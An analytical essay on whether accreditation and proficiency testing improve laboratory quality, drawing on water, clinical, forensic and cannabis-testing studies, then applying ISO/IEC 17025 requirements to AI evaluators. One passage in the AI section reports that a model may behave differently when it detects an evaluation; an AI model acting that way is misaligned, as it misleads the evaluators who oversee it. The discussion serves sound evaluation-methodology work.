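A Canadian comparison of environmental laboratories looks much more favourable to accreditation. SCC/CAEAL's *Accreditation of Laboratories in Canada with a Focus on Drinking Water Testing* (2001) covers six rounds of proficiency tests over three years and five measurements, including dissolved iron and faecal bacteria. It compares 528 results from accredited laboratories with 528 from unaccredited ones that received identical samples. On average, roughly 6 percent of results from accredited laboratories were unsatisfactory, compared with 17 percent from unaccredited ones, and the accredited laboratories did better on all five measurements.

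The two organisations behind the paper ran the accreditation programme. Their comparison is partly circular, so the conclusion is not the "obvious one" they describe. A laboratory had to do well in these same proficiency tests to become accredited. If it then failed a test twice in a row, its accreditation for that test was suspended, and a third failure removed the test from its scope. A laboratory might therefore be in the unaccredited group because of its poor scores. The 528 results may also come from few laboratories. If each laboratory had one score per measurement per round, each group had only about 18 laboratories, and a handful of bad ones could account for much of the difference.

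This filtering still helps customers, who want a good laboratory whether accreditation improved it or only identified it. But a government that makes accreditation compulsory, as Ontario was then doing for drinking water testing, can't assume that the laboratories it forces to join will come to perform like those that volunteered.

There is much more data on American medical laboratories, though it bears less directly on accreditation. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) made proficiency testing compulsory for laboratories that perform certain listed tests on patients' samples. Sites that do only simple "waived" tests, such as basic blood glucose checks, are exempt. *Variation in Proficiency Testing Performance by Testing Site* (Stull, Hearn and colleagues, 1998) covers all the electronically reported scores for 1994, over 1.2 million from 17,058 sites. Hospitals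 and independent laboratories performed satisfactorily 97 percent of the time, and all other sites, such as doctors' offices, did so 91 percent of the time. The odds of an unsatisfactory score were 2.89 times as high at the other sites, and at least twice as high for every substance tested.

The gap is too consistent to be due to chance, but it has many possible explanations. Hospitals have more specialised staff, better equipment and more samples to practise on. Their laboratories also had more experience of compulsory tests. According to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a guide in a trade magazine, the earlier federal law of 1967 had applied only to hospital laboratories and to those that tested specimens from other states, so 1994 was the first year of compulsory tests for many of the other sites. The study is therefore good evidence that different kinds of laboratory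 perform differently, but only weak evidence of how regulation affects any one of them.

### Improvement from round to round

Following laboratories over time avoids some of these problems, because it compares each laboratory with its own earlier results. In such studies, scores usually improve. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008), a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cites several examples. In a ten-year study of doctors' offices, clinics and small hospitals, failure rates for blood chemistry and blood counts fell significantly. Laboratories in another scheme improved quickly during their first three or four years and more slowly after that.

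In the first few years, participants probably do a good deal of learning how to take the test. They get used to the forms and to the way the samples arrive, and organisers improve their materials, but none of this helps patients. Poor laboratories also drop out, which lowers the failure rate even if no laboratory improves. If 100 laboratories take part, the same ten fail every round, and five of those ten stop offering the test, the failure rate falls from 10 percent to 5/95, or 5.3 percent. Patients may still be better off because five bad laboratories have stopped testing them, but organisers usually advertise a different benefit.

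Peterson and colleagues also list changes that should help patients, such as correcting faulty methods, buying more accurate instruments and training staff better. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from each cause.

More recent work from Africa has similar limits. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* covers 3,807 test items sent to specialised hospitals in northwest Ethiopia between 2020 and 2022. The failure rate fell from 40.3 percent in 2020 to 20.6 percent in 2022. The odds of failure were about seven times as high when a laboratory had taken no corrective action after an earlier bad result. This may be because corrective action works, but a badly run laboratory might both ignore its bad scores and keep getting them for other reasons. The odds were about as high when a laboratory reported results without the proper unit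 of measurement, so some of the failures may have been clerical.

*Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)* describes a laboratory in Burkina Faso that kept up high scores for five years, and credits proficiency testing with improving its technicians' skill at recognising malaria parasites. That may well be true, but with only one laboratory and no comparison, the scores can't show what would have happened without the tests.

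All of these studies measure quality by proficiency test scores, on the assumption that a laboratory that does well on a test sample does equally well on a customer's sample. Peterson and colleagues call this assumption largely untested, and found no single study that clearly shows that proficiency testing reduces errors in routine work. The working group behind their report included executives of organisations that sell proficiency tests, who had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

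### Why declared samples get special care

Most proficiency tests are declared, so the laboratory knows which sample is the test. The sample often comes in an unusual container, and staff may have to flag it in the computer system to avoid creating a record for a nonexistent patient. Unlike patients' blood, some test materials arrive freeze-dried and need water added.

A laboratory has good reason to treat a proficiency test sample carefully, because it can lose its accreditation over a bad score, and one customer's sample rarely matters as much. Peterson and colleagues describe reports from the two decades before CLIA of laboratories that gave every test sample to their best analyst, or measured it several times and reported the average. Some reportedly also compared answers with other laboratories before submitting them.

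Laboratories undermine a proficiency test more by comparing answers than by repeating the measurement. In the earlier example of three laboratories, repeating the test barely reduced the standard deviation of 0.43. But if three such laboratories pool their results and each reports the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.43/√3, or 0.25. Pooling hides the bias that a proficiency test is meant to reveal. It can also distort a consensus value, because the organiser counts one shared answer three times.

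CLIA requires laboratories to test proficiency testing samples in the same way as patients' samples. It forbids them to share results or to refer a test sample, which means sending it to another laboratory for analysis. The original law required regulators to revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year if it referred a sample intentionally. An honest laboratory that routinely sent unusual patient samples elsewhere for confirmation would break the ban on referral if it treated a test sample the same way, as CLIA also required. Congress gave regulators more discretion over the penalty in 2012.

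The ban on referring test samples to another laboratory is at least enforceable, because the transfer leaves records at both laboratories. It is much harder to prove that a chemist was more careful than usual with a test sample.

### Declared and disguised samples compared

To find out how much special care with test samples affects results, researchers send laboratories blind samples, which are disguised as ordinary work. In the best-known early study, published in 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories that screened patients for methadone clinics. The share of cocaine-containing samples that a laboratory missed ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

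*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) described a pilot study of fifty commercial laboratories that had volunteered. The samples contained either no drug or about as much as a casual user's urine would. The laboratories did about as well on declared samples as laboratories in existing programmes, but they missed more drugs in blind samples.

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) gives a more precise comparison, because up to 42 certified laboratories received the same proficiency test samples both openly and disguised as patients' blood. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent of the target, whichever was greater. Laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5 percent of the open samples, compared with 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

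A laboratory usually passes a CLIA round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. If errors were independent and equally common at every laboratory, a laboratory would fail about 2 percent of rounds at the error rate found on declared samples, and about 22 percent at the rate found on blind samples. In practice the errors were concentrated in some laboratories, and seven of the 22 in the first phase scored below the pass mark on blind samples but above it on declared ones.

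Parsons and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of laboratories make a special effort with declared samples, but they consider most of the differences clinically insignificant. That is reasonable for most of the laboratories, but nearly a third of the first group would have failed a test that they officially passed.

EPA found something similar with lead in house dust and paint. In the pilot study reported in EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), twelve customers of recognised laboratories hid test samples among their own samples in three rounds. The test samples came from the same batches as an earlier declared round, in which all the laboratories had reported acceptable results. When the samples were hidden, 29 results, about 11 percent, were outside the limits of the declared round.

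The problems varied, as the averages for four of the laboratories show. The averages are percentages of the target amount, and the acceptable range was about 73 to 127 percent for this type of dust sample and 82 to 118 percent for paint.

| Laboratory and sample | Declared | Blind, round 1 | Blind, round 2 | Blind, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, dust | 114 | 117 | 113 | 110 |
| 6, dust | 112 | 85 | 74 | 70 |
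| 7, dust | 95 | 2 | 77 | 103 |
| 9, paint | 84 | 52 | 307 | 222 |

Laboratory 2 did equally well whether or not it knew about the test. Laboratory 6's results seem to have drifted downwards. Laboratory 7's first blind result was too low by a factor of nearly 50, which looks more like a mistake in a dilution or a unit than poor chemistry. Each dust sample contained 129 micrograms of lead, and the federal action level was 100 micrograms per square foot. If each wipe had come from one square foot of floor, laboratory 7 in the first round and laboratory 6 in the third would have told a family that a contaminated floor was below the action level.

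The pilot is less conclusive than it looks, partly because it compared only about 31 declared results with 257 blind ones. Each laboratory had analysed just one declared sample of each type. If the true error rate had been 11 percent for both, the chance of no errors in 31 independent results would have been about 2 percent. But the errors clustered in a few laboratories, so the real chance was higher. The blind rounds also took place over several months, which gave instruments more time to go wrong. Still, even without the outliers, the blind dust results varied about twice as much as the same laboratories' declared results.

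Easier samples, as well as special care, can explain such gaps. Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared how well laboratories in New York State identified fungi in declared tests and in patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast, but significantly higher in patients' specimens for several other fungi. The declared tests were easier because they used ideal examples grown under the best conditions. *Blind testing in firearms* notes the same complaint about proficiency tests in forensic science. An organiser can partly fix this by sending harder samples, which don't need to be disguised.

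### Blind testing in Houston, and what it costs

The Houston Forensic Science Center, an accredited laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has made blind tests part of its normal work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent cases, with names, addresses and police case numbers, and submit them through the police property room. By 2018 they aimed to make 5 percent of the casework in each field a blind test. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the laboratory completed 901 blind tests. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, and the laboratory judged all 901 satisfactory.

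If the cases were a fair sample, no failures in 901 would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate was below about 0.3 percent. But nearly three quarters were blood alcohol or drug cases. The laboratory had completed only 25 blind firearms cases and 16 blind DNA cases, too few to rule out error rates as high as 11 percent for firearms and 17 percent for DNA.

The standard for "satisfactory" was also fairly generous. An analyst could pass a fingerprint case without finding a print, as long as they used the right technique. In one case an analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and in another both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a request for fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after each, but counted neither as a failure. It also attributed every unexpected result to the preparation of the sample. For example, an analyst correctly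 found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. Some scepticism is still reasonable, since the laboratory set and marked its own tests and explained the unexpected results itself.

The programme is more convincing as a way of finding faults that a declared test can't detect. Blind cases pass through storage, paperwork and reporting like any other case, so they can expose a missed tick on a form, which would never have come up in a proficiency test that arrived by post with its own instructions. In a related exercise, a second firearms examiner reviewed evidence without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The two initially disagreed in eight of forty cases but settled all eight by discussion.

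Experienced analysts are hard to fool. Some spotted tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One fingerprint examiner noticed that the prints on a crowbar were in places where nobody using it would put their hands, and a firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identifies a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. This encourages analysts to report their suspicions, which helps the quality staff make more convincing tests, but it also keeps everyone on the lookout. If analysts are more careful because any case might be a test, the error rate in the blind tests is a fair estimate for Houston, but not for laboratories without such a programme.

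In 2018 the supplies for the blind tests cost about $30,000, nearly all of it for blood samples with known alcohol levels. The laboratory's ordinary proficiency tests cost about $28,000. The main expense of blind testing is staff. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. If each cost $80,000 a year (an invented figure), staff would cost more than five times as much as the supplies.

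The police also had to provide case numbers, drugs and guns that were due to be destroyed, and officers willing to lend their names to false requests. An outside organiser who wants to test a commercial laboratory this way needs real customers to submit the samples as their own. EPA had trouble recruiting them and had to reimburse them for the analyses. The paint in its test samples was ground to a fine powder, unlike anything an inspector would scrape off a wall, so EPA told customers to describe it as coming from painted brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. EPA left out soil because the test samples weighed one gram and real ones weigh five to ten.

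Blind tests are therefore likely to remain a supplement. Parsons and colleagues suggest using them occasionally, as a deterrent. This seems sensible, because a laboratory that expects one or two disguised samples a year, but can't tell which they are, has some reason to be careful with every sample.

### Melamine, and results that agree but mislead

Even a perfect blind test can miss a problem if the method measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is melamine, an industrial chemical that suppliers in China added to wheat gluten and milk to make them appear higher in protein. The gluten went into pet food and killed cats and dogs in North America in 2007. In 2008, contaminated infant formula made about 300,000 children in China ill and killed at least six.

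The standard test for protein in milk, the Kjeldahl method, estimates protein from nitrogen. The chemist digests the sample in hot acid to turn its nitrogen into an ammonium salt, measures the nitrogen, and multiplies by 6.38, because milk protein is normally about 16 percent nitrogen. Melamine is about 67 percent nitrogen, so each gram of it counts as 0.67 × 6.38, or roughly 4.3 grams of protein.

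Suppose a dealer adds water to milk with 3.2 percent protein until the added water makes up a quarter of the mixture. The protein content falls to 2.4 percent. Melamine registers as about 4.3 times its weight in protein, so the dealer can bring the reading back to 3.2 percent by adding 0.8/4.3, or about 0.19 percent, melamine, which is less than two grams per kilogram.

Twenty competent laboratories that tested this milk would all report about 3.2 percent. Their repeatability and reproducibility would be excellent, and their measurements of nitrogen would be correct and traceable. All twenty would score well in a proficiency test with a consensus value, whether or not the sample was disguised. An assessor would find that they used a recognised method and had verified it properly. The mistake was to assume that nearly all the nitrogen in milk comes from protein, which was true until somebody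 had a reason to add nitrogen from another source.

The organiser of a proficiency test could have exposed the weakness by sending laboratories milk with a known amount of protein and another source of nitrogen. But the organiser would have thought of this only if they already suspected this kind of fraud, and anyone who suspected it could have tested for melamine. A better method is to separate the protein from the rest of the sample before measuring the nitrogen, but a laboratory will not discover that it needs this method by repeating the old one more carefully.

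A milder version of the problem arises in ordinary medicine. American proficiency tests often judge a laboratory against a peer group that uses the same instrument and method. If every instrument of one type reads too high, the laboratories using them agree with one another and pass. Peterson and colleagues mention that several methods of measuring haemoglobin A1c, which is used to diagnose diabetes, differ from the reference method. The usual threshold for diagnosis is 6.5 percent. If an instrument reads 0.4 percentage points too high (an invented figure), a patient whose true value is 6.2 percent will appear to have diabetes, even if the laboratory has passed every proficiency test.

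Proficiency tests also don't detect errors made before a sample reaches the laboratory, such as a nurse drawing blood from the wrong patient or a doctor ordering the wrong test.

### Cannabis laboratories and their customers

In some markets, the customer who pays for a test wants a particular answer. Washington State requires licensed cannabis producers to have their products tested, and the producers choose the laboratory. *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018) analysed the state's records and found that certified laboratories reported systematically different levels of cannabinoids such as THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. One of the two researchers worked for Leafly, a cannabis company, but the data are public. *Author Correction* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2020) removed duplicate entries that their software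 had missed, which changed the figures but not the conclusions.

These laboratories did not all receive the same samples, so a laboratory might report higher levels because its customers grow stronger plants. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) examined 142,000 results from Washington and 55,000 from Nevada, and found a pattern that is harder to explain innocently. Flower with more THC sells for more, and many shops and buyers look for at least 20 percent, a figure with no biological significance. If plants vary naturally, there should be about as many results just above 20 percent as just below, but in both states the number of results jumped at 20 percent.

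The jump could have causes other than laboratories falsifying results. Growers could pick their best buds for the sample, or have a batch retested until it passed. Even if every laboratory were honest, growers' choice of laboratory would push the reported numbers up. Suppose five laboratories test flower that contains 19 percent THC and, because of their biases, report 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21 percent. Growers who compare prices and results will tend to move to the last two, which will expand while the others lose business. The average result reported for products on sale will then be too high.

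Shoppers do seem to get less THC than the label states. *Evaluation of dispensaries' cannabis flowers for accuracy of labeling of cannabinoids content* reports on 107 products bought in Colorado, Oregon and California. The average THC content on the labels was up to 30 percent higher than the average the researchers measured. Some of the gap may be due to THC breaking down in storage.

State certification in these markets isn't the same as accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, so the studies don't directly test accreditation, but they do show how a laboratory could pass every check and still report misleading results. The organiser who sends a declared proficiency sample has no stake in whether the result is high or low, so a laboratory can measure that sample accurately and still give growers the results they want on their own samples. An assessor who watches a few well-run tests is unlikely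 to notice. A regulator would learn more by buying flower in a shop, dividing it up and sending the portions to several laboratories under growers' names.

### The case for the defence

Accreditation and proficiency testing are supposed to catch laboratories that are badly wrong. They weren't designed to catch unsuspected fraud or to make a good laboratory slightly better, so their defenders can concede most of the points above. In the food study, outliers were half as common where the method was accredited, which suggests that accreditation may help catch bad laboratories. Declared tests can help too, because a failure is informative even when a pass is not. A laboratory that gets a sample badly wrong while trying its hardest is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day.

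They can also point out that much of the benefit comes after a bad score. Peterson and colleagues cite a study by the College of American Pathologists, which runs the largest American schemes for medical laboratories. The study examined what laboratory directors found when they investigated repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations identified and corrected a problem with an instrument, a method or another technical part of the test. Only 4.4 percent of the failures were due to the material or format of the proficiency test itself. In another study, more than half the laboratories had set the limits for their daily checks wider than the instrument's manufacturer recommended. A laboratory that tightens those limits after a bad score will also catch more errors in patients' samples, even if it took special care with the proficiency test.

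This argument depends on the laboratory learning of an error in time to trace its cause. If the report takes weeks to arrive, the reagents may be used up and the instrument recalibrated, so that nobody can work out what went wrong. Peterson and colleagues heard of laboratories that had to analyse the next round of samples before receiving their results from the last one.

Proficiency tests can help even laboratories that never fail them. Organisers sort the results by instrument and method, so buyers can see which instruments disagree with the rest or give erratic results. Those instruments tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. Comparing participants with non-participants would not show this benefit, because a laboratory that has never taken a proficiency test can buy the better instrument too.

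## Can AI evaluations meet the requirements set for laboratory tests?

An AI evaluator that applied for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 today could probably meet the requirements on records, software and impartiality. It would have much more trouble showing that its tests measure the right thing and how uncertain its results are.

A hypothetical evaluator tests an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. It gives the agent 100 cyber tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. The agent attempts each task five times and succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts. The evaluator might report only this success rate on these tasks. It might also claim that the agent would do about as well on similar tasks, or that a criminal could use it to break into a typical company's network. The last claim matters most to the public and needs the most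 evidence.

| Requirement | What the evaluator would need | State today |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the item | Model version, system prompt, tools, safeguards | Possible now |
| Records and reporting | Full logs, settings, code versions | Possible now |
| Control of software | Tested code, controlled changes | Possible now |
| Impartiality | A continual search for conflicts of interest | Possible now |
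| Staff competence | Criteria for skill in elicitation | Needs agreed criteria |
| Method validation | Evidence that the tasks support the claim | Needs agreed methods |
| AI graders | Checks against human markers | Needs agreed methods |
| Measurement uncertainty | Figures for tasks, attempts, graders and elicitation | Needs agreed methods; none for elicitation |
| Traceability | A reference outside the evaluator | No clear counterpart |

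### Identifying the agent and keeping records

A chemist can identify a sample by labelling and sealing its bottle, but an evaluator identifying an AI agent has to record the exact version of the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), its tools, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. A change in any of these can change the score. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to a defined version, setup and use, and that evaluators should reassess the system after an update. This is close to the laboratory rule that results relate only to the items tested.

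An evaluator that has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can record a digital fingerprint of them, but one that reaches the model through a company's servers has to trust the version label. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten governments' AI institutes), warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The evaluator could adapt the wording that laboratories use when a customer has collected the water sample, and state that its results apply to the model as served on certain dates.

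Records are easier to keep than in chemistry, because software can log everything the agent receives and does. The International Network recommends keeping those logs with the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. Even with perfect records, it may be impossible to repeat the test. Unlike a chemist, who can usually keep part of a water sample, an evaluator can rarely keep a copy of a commercial model, and the developer may withdraw it.

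Accreditation bodies already deal with tests that resemble AI evaluations. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes an accredited laboratory in Tunisia whose tools change rapidly and whose results are verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive. The laboratory's procedures called for E_n scores, which require a numerical uncertainty that verdicts don't have. In one assessment, after the laboratory applied written decision rules and linked each verdict to evidence, 37 of the 41 applicable verdicts changed from inconclusive to pass. The rules clearly produced firmer answers, but those answers may not be right, since a rule that resolved every doubt in the customer's favour would also have turned inconclusive verdicts into passes.

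### Reports and Evaluation Cards

Most published AI results would not meet the requirements for laboratory reports. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result, outside parties had reported 16.6 percent of these settings and developers none.

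Reuel and colleagues propose a standard record, the Evaluation Card, which flags missing settings and thin documentation, shows who reported the result, and indicates when two scores aren't comparable. It also links each score to a specific benchmark, part of that benchmark and metric. The metric can matter a great deal, because two very different figures could both appear in a headline as an agent's "success rate". For example, if an agent succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

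Evaluators may leave parts of a card blank, whereas an accredited laboratory must state its method in a report. Even a complete card can describe a test that measures the wrong thing. A separate reporting standard, STREAM, covers evaluations concerned with chemical and biological weapons. The American nonprofit evaluator METR contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

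Confidentiality is a harder problem than format. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An accredited laboratory could probably publish a redacted report too, since ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to give a full report only to the customer. That works well when only the customer relies on the result, but in AI evaluation the public often relies on it too and sees only the redacted report.

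### Staff, impartiality and AEF-1

An evaluator can already write down what each job requires, but it would be setting its own standard, especially for elicitation, which has no generally accepted qualification. Regulators are still discussing what to require, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on the subject. In the meantime, an evaluator could test new staff by asking them to match a score that an experienced colleague has already obtained from the same model.

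AI evaluators have written their own rules on impartiality. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum has twelve member organisations, many with close ties to the AI industry and its donors, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

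AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation is working for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

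In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment question misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment, and METR still correctly answered "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet and still filled in the checklist truthfully. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.

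ISO/IEC 17025 might catch more of these cases, because it requires the laboratory to look for risks continually instead of answering fixed questions, and an assessor could ask about job offers. It is looser in another respect, because a developer's own test team could be accredited. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that are owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or are paid according to what they find.

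Neither standard removes the evaluator's dependence on developers for access. A water laboratory that offends one customer has many others, but only a handful of developers make the most advanced AI models, and any of them can refuse to give an evaluator access again.

### Do the tasks measure what the evaluator claims?

Laboratories can usually rely on the publisher of a method to have validated it, but AI evaluators seldom can. Reuel and colleagues checked how much of the expected documentation each benchmark had and found a median of 10.7 percent. Someone may have validated a benchmark without documenting it, but an evaluator that can't find the evidence would have to produce it.

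The International Network advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, inspect the tasks, compare the benchmark with similar ones, and explain why the score should be relevant to real use. For the cyber tasks, an evaluator could check whether experienced security testers do much better than novices, and whether agents with higher scores also get further in a realistic network that people are defending. The evaluator should also read the agent's transcripts, because the agent may have found a solution online or in a file left on the server, or the developer may have trained the model on the answers.

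A careful evaluator can fix those faults one at a time. The way people choose tasks is harder to fix. They prefer tasks that a computer can mark, but breaking into a company may depend on skills that are hard to mark automatically, such as deceiving an employee or staying unnoticed for a month. An agent that completes 60 percent of the tasks might therefore be much less dangerous than people would infer from its score.

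Another difficulty is that a model, unlike a water sample, may behave differently when something in the task suggests it is being evaluated. The International Network notes that this can happen even if the model's written output never mentions an evaluation. The nearest equivalent in laboratories is an analyst who takes special care with a sample they know is a test, but the sample itself stays the same.

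Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to validate such a test. The International Network's document excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, although it says much of its advice applies to agents. It builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In an earlier outline for an international standard on AI testing, NIST declined to prescribe methods because they were changing rapidly.

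### How uncertain is the 60 percent?

Part of the uncertainty is fairly easy to calculate, in much the same way as chemists split the variance in a collaborative study. Each attempt counts as 1 or 0, so with an average of 0.6 the variance of a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Some tasks are easier than others. If the agent's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4, then 0.16 of the variance lies between tasks and the remaining 0.08 between attempts at the same task. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard uncertainty is

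*u* = √(0.16/*n* + 0.08/(*nk*))

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | *u*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 |

An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by adding new tasks, but hardly by repeating the same ones. If it treated its 500 attempts as independent, it would calculate an uncertainty of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points, about half the correct figure. Results on tasks built on the same software are probably correlated, which would make the true uncertainty even larger.

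These figures apply to the claim about similar tasks. If the evaluator reports only on these 100 tasks, the variation between tasks no longer contributes to the uncertainty, and *u* is 1.3 points. If a report doesn't state which claim its uncertainty applies to, readers could therefore misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of three.

NIST's report AI 800-3 uses a statistical model to estimate both kinds of variation and the difficulty of each question. NIST tried this on 22 AI models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, and says that in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. But the calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection. Nobody has a list of all cyber tasks to sample from, so "similar tasks" means tasks that the same people might have written.

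The effect of elicitation is harder to quantify. An evaluator that adjusts its prompts and tools until the agent does well on the reported tasks will overstate the result. The International Network therefore recommends adjusting them on separate tasks, and suggests as a starting point using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. This is good practice, but if only 25 of the 100 tasks remain for the final score, *u* rises to 8.4 points. An evaluator with few tasks must therefore accept either a biased score or a very imprecise one.

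Even then, a more skilled team might have got 75 percent out of the same agent, and there is no formula for calculating that gap. The evaluator can at least show how the score changed with more effort. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, 60 percent is better read as a minimum.

### AI graders as instruments

In some cyber tasks, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, which a simple program can check. In others, the agent writes a report about a flaw, and another AI model grades the report. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the grading model would count as equipment that affects the result, so the evaluator would have to check it before use and after any change. The standard's allowance for ordinary commercial software used as designed wouldn't help much, because few general-purpose models were designed to grade reports on security flaws.

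Suppose an AI grader marks every attempt and accepts 95 percent of real successes and 10 percent of failures. An agent with a true success rate of 60 percent would score 57 + 4 = 61 percent, which is close to its true rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A weaker agent with a true rate of 20 percent would score 19 + 8 = 27 percent. Running more attempts wouldn't reveal the error, just as taking more readings didn't reveal that the calibration solution had evaporated.

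If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10)

The evaluator can only estimate the grader's error rates, by having people mark a sample of the same attempts. If the grader accepted five of 50 attempts that people marked as failures, its true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. A reported score of 61 percent could then correspond to a true success rate of 54 to 63 percent, a standard uncertainty of roughly 2.4 points. Combining this with the 4.2 points from tasks and attempts gives √(4.2² + 2.4²) ≈ 4.8 points. The evaluator could double this, as is usual, and report 60 ± 10 percent, noting that the range leaves out uncertainty from elicitation.

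The check also soon goes out of date. A newer agent might write more convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, so a grader that did well on last year's agents could accept far more failed attempts from this year's. Evaluators would have to agree on how many attempts people should mark, and how often.

### Looking for a reference

Hacking ability has no SI unit, so an AI evaluator would need some other reference, as laboratories do for the octane number of petrol. One option is to keep an unchanged copy of a model with downloadable weights, run it on the same tasks before each evaluation, and chart its scores as laboratories chart the results of a daily control sample. A sudden drop would show that something in the evaluator's code, tools or grader had changed. This check would provide little evidence of whether the evaluator can get the best performance from a newer and stronger model.

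A common set of tasks held by one trusted organisation would be closer to a real reference. In July, NIST started a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). If NIST or another body held cyber tasks in this way, evaluators could compare their results with that body's. The set would need replacing when tasks leaked into training data or became too easy, and the organisation would then have to run the same models on both sets to relate the new scores to the old ones.

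As a less demanding check, the International Network suggests comparing results from an exploratory set of two to five tasks with scores that the developer or others have published. With five tasks tried once each, the standard uncertainty is about 22 points, so the comparison would reveal only a gross fault. If the only published score is the developer's, the evaluator's reference comes from the company it is supposed to check.

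### Accrediting before the methods are ready

Some proposals would leave accreditation or certification until later. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts standard test procedures and tools before certification. The procedures it lists deal with matters such as classification accuracy and the robustness of image recognition, and none covers an agent that attacks servers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly constructed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, an accredited evaluator might report that an agent scored low on 100 tasks, and the developer might then announce that an accredited evaluator had found the agent safe. Results from competent laboratories could have supported a similar claim about the watered-down milk in the melamine case.

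The case for accrediting AI evaluators now is that much of ISO/IEC 17025 would be useful whatever the state of their methods. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that accreditation can verify the competence of organisations that assess AI systems, but NATA stands to benefit from accreditation and offers no evidence from AI. The reporting figures are a better argument, because an accredited evaluator would have to record the settings that are missing from nearly all published results. If it discovered that its grader had been counting failures as successes, it would also have to work out which earlier reports were affected and tell its customers. It could do both without a validated theory of cyber risk.

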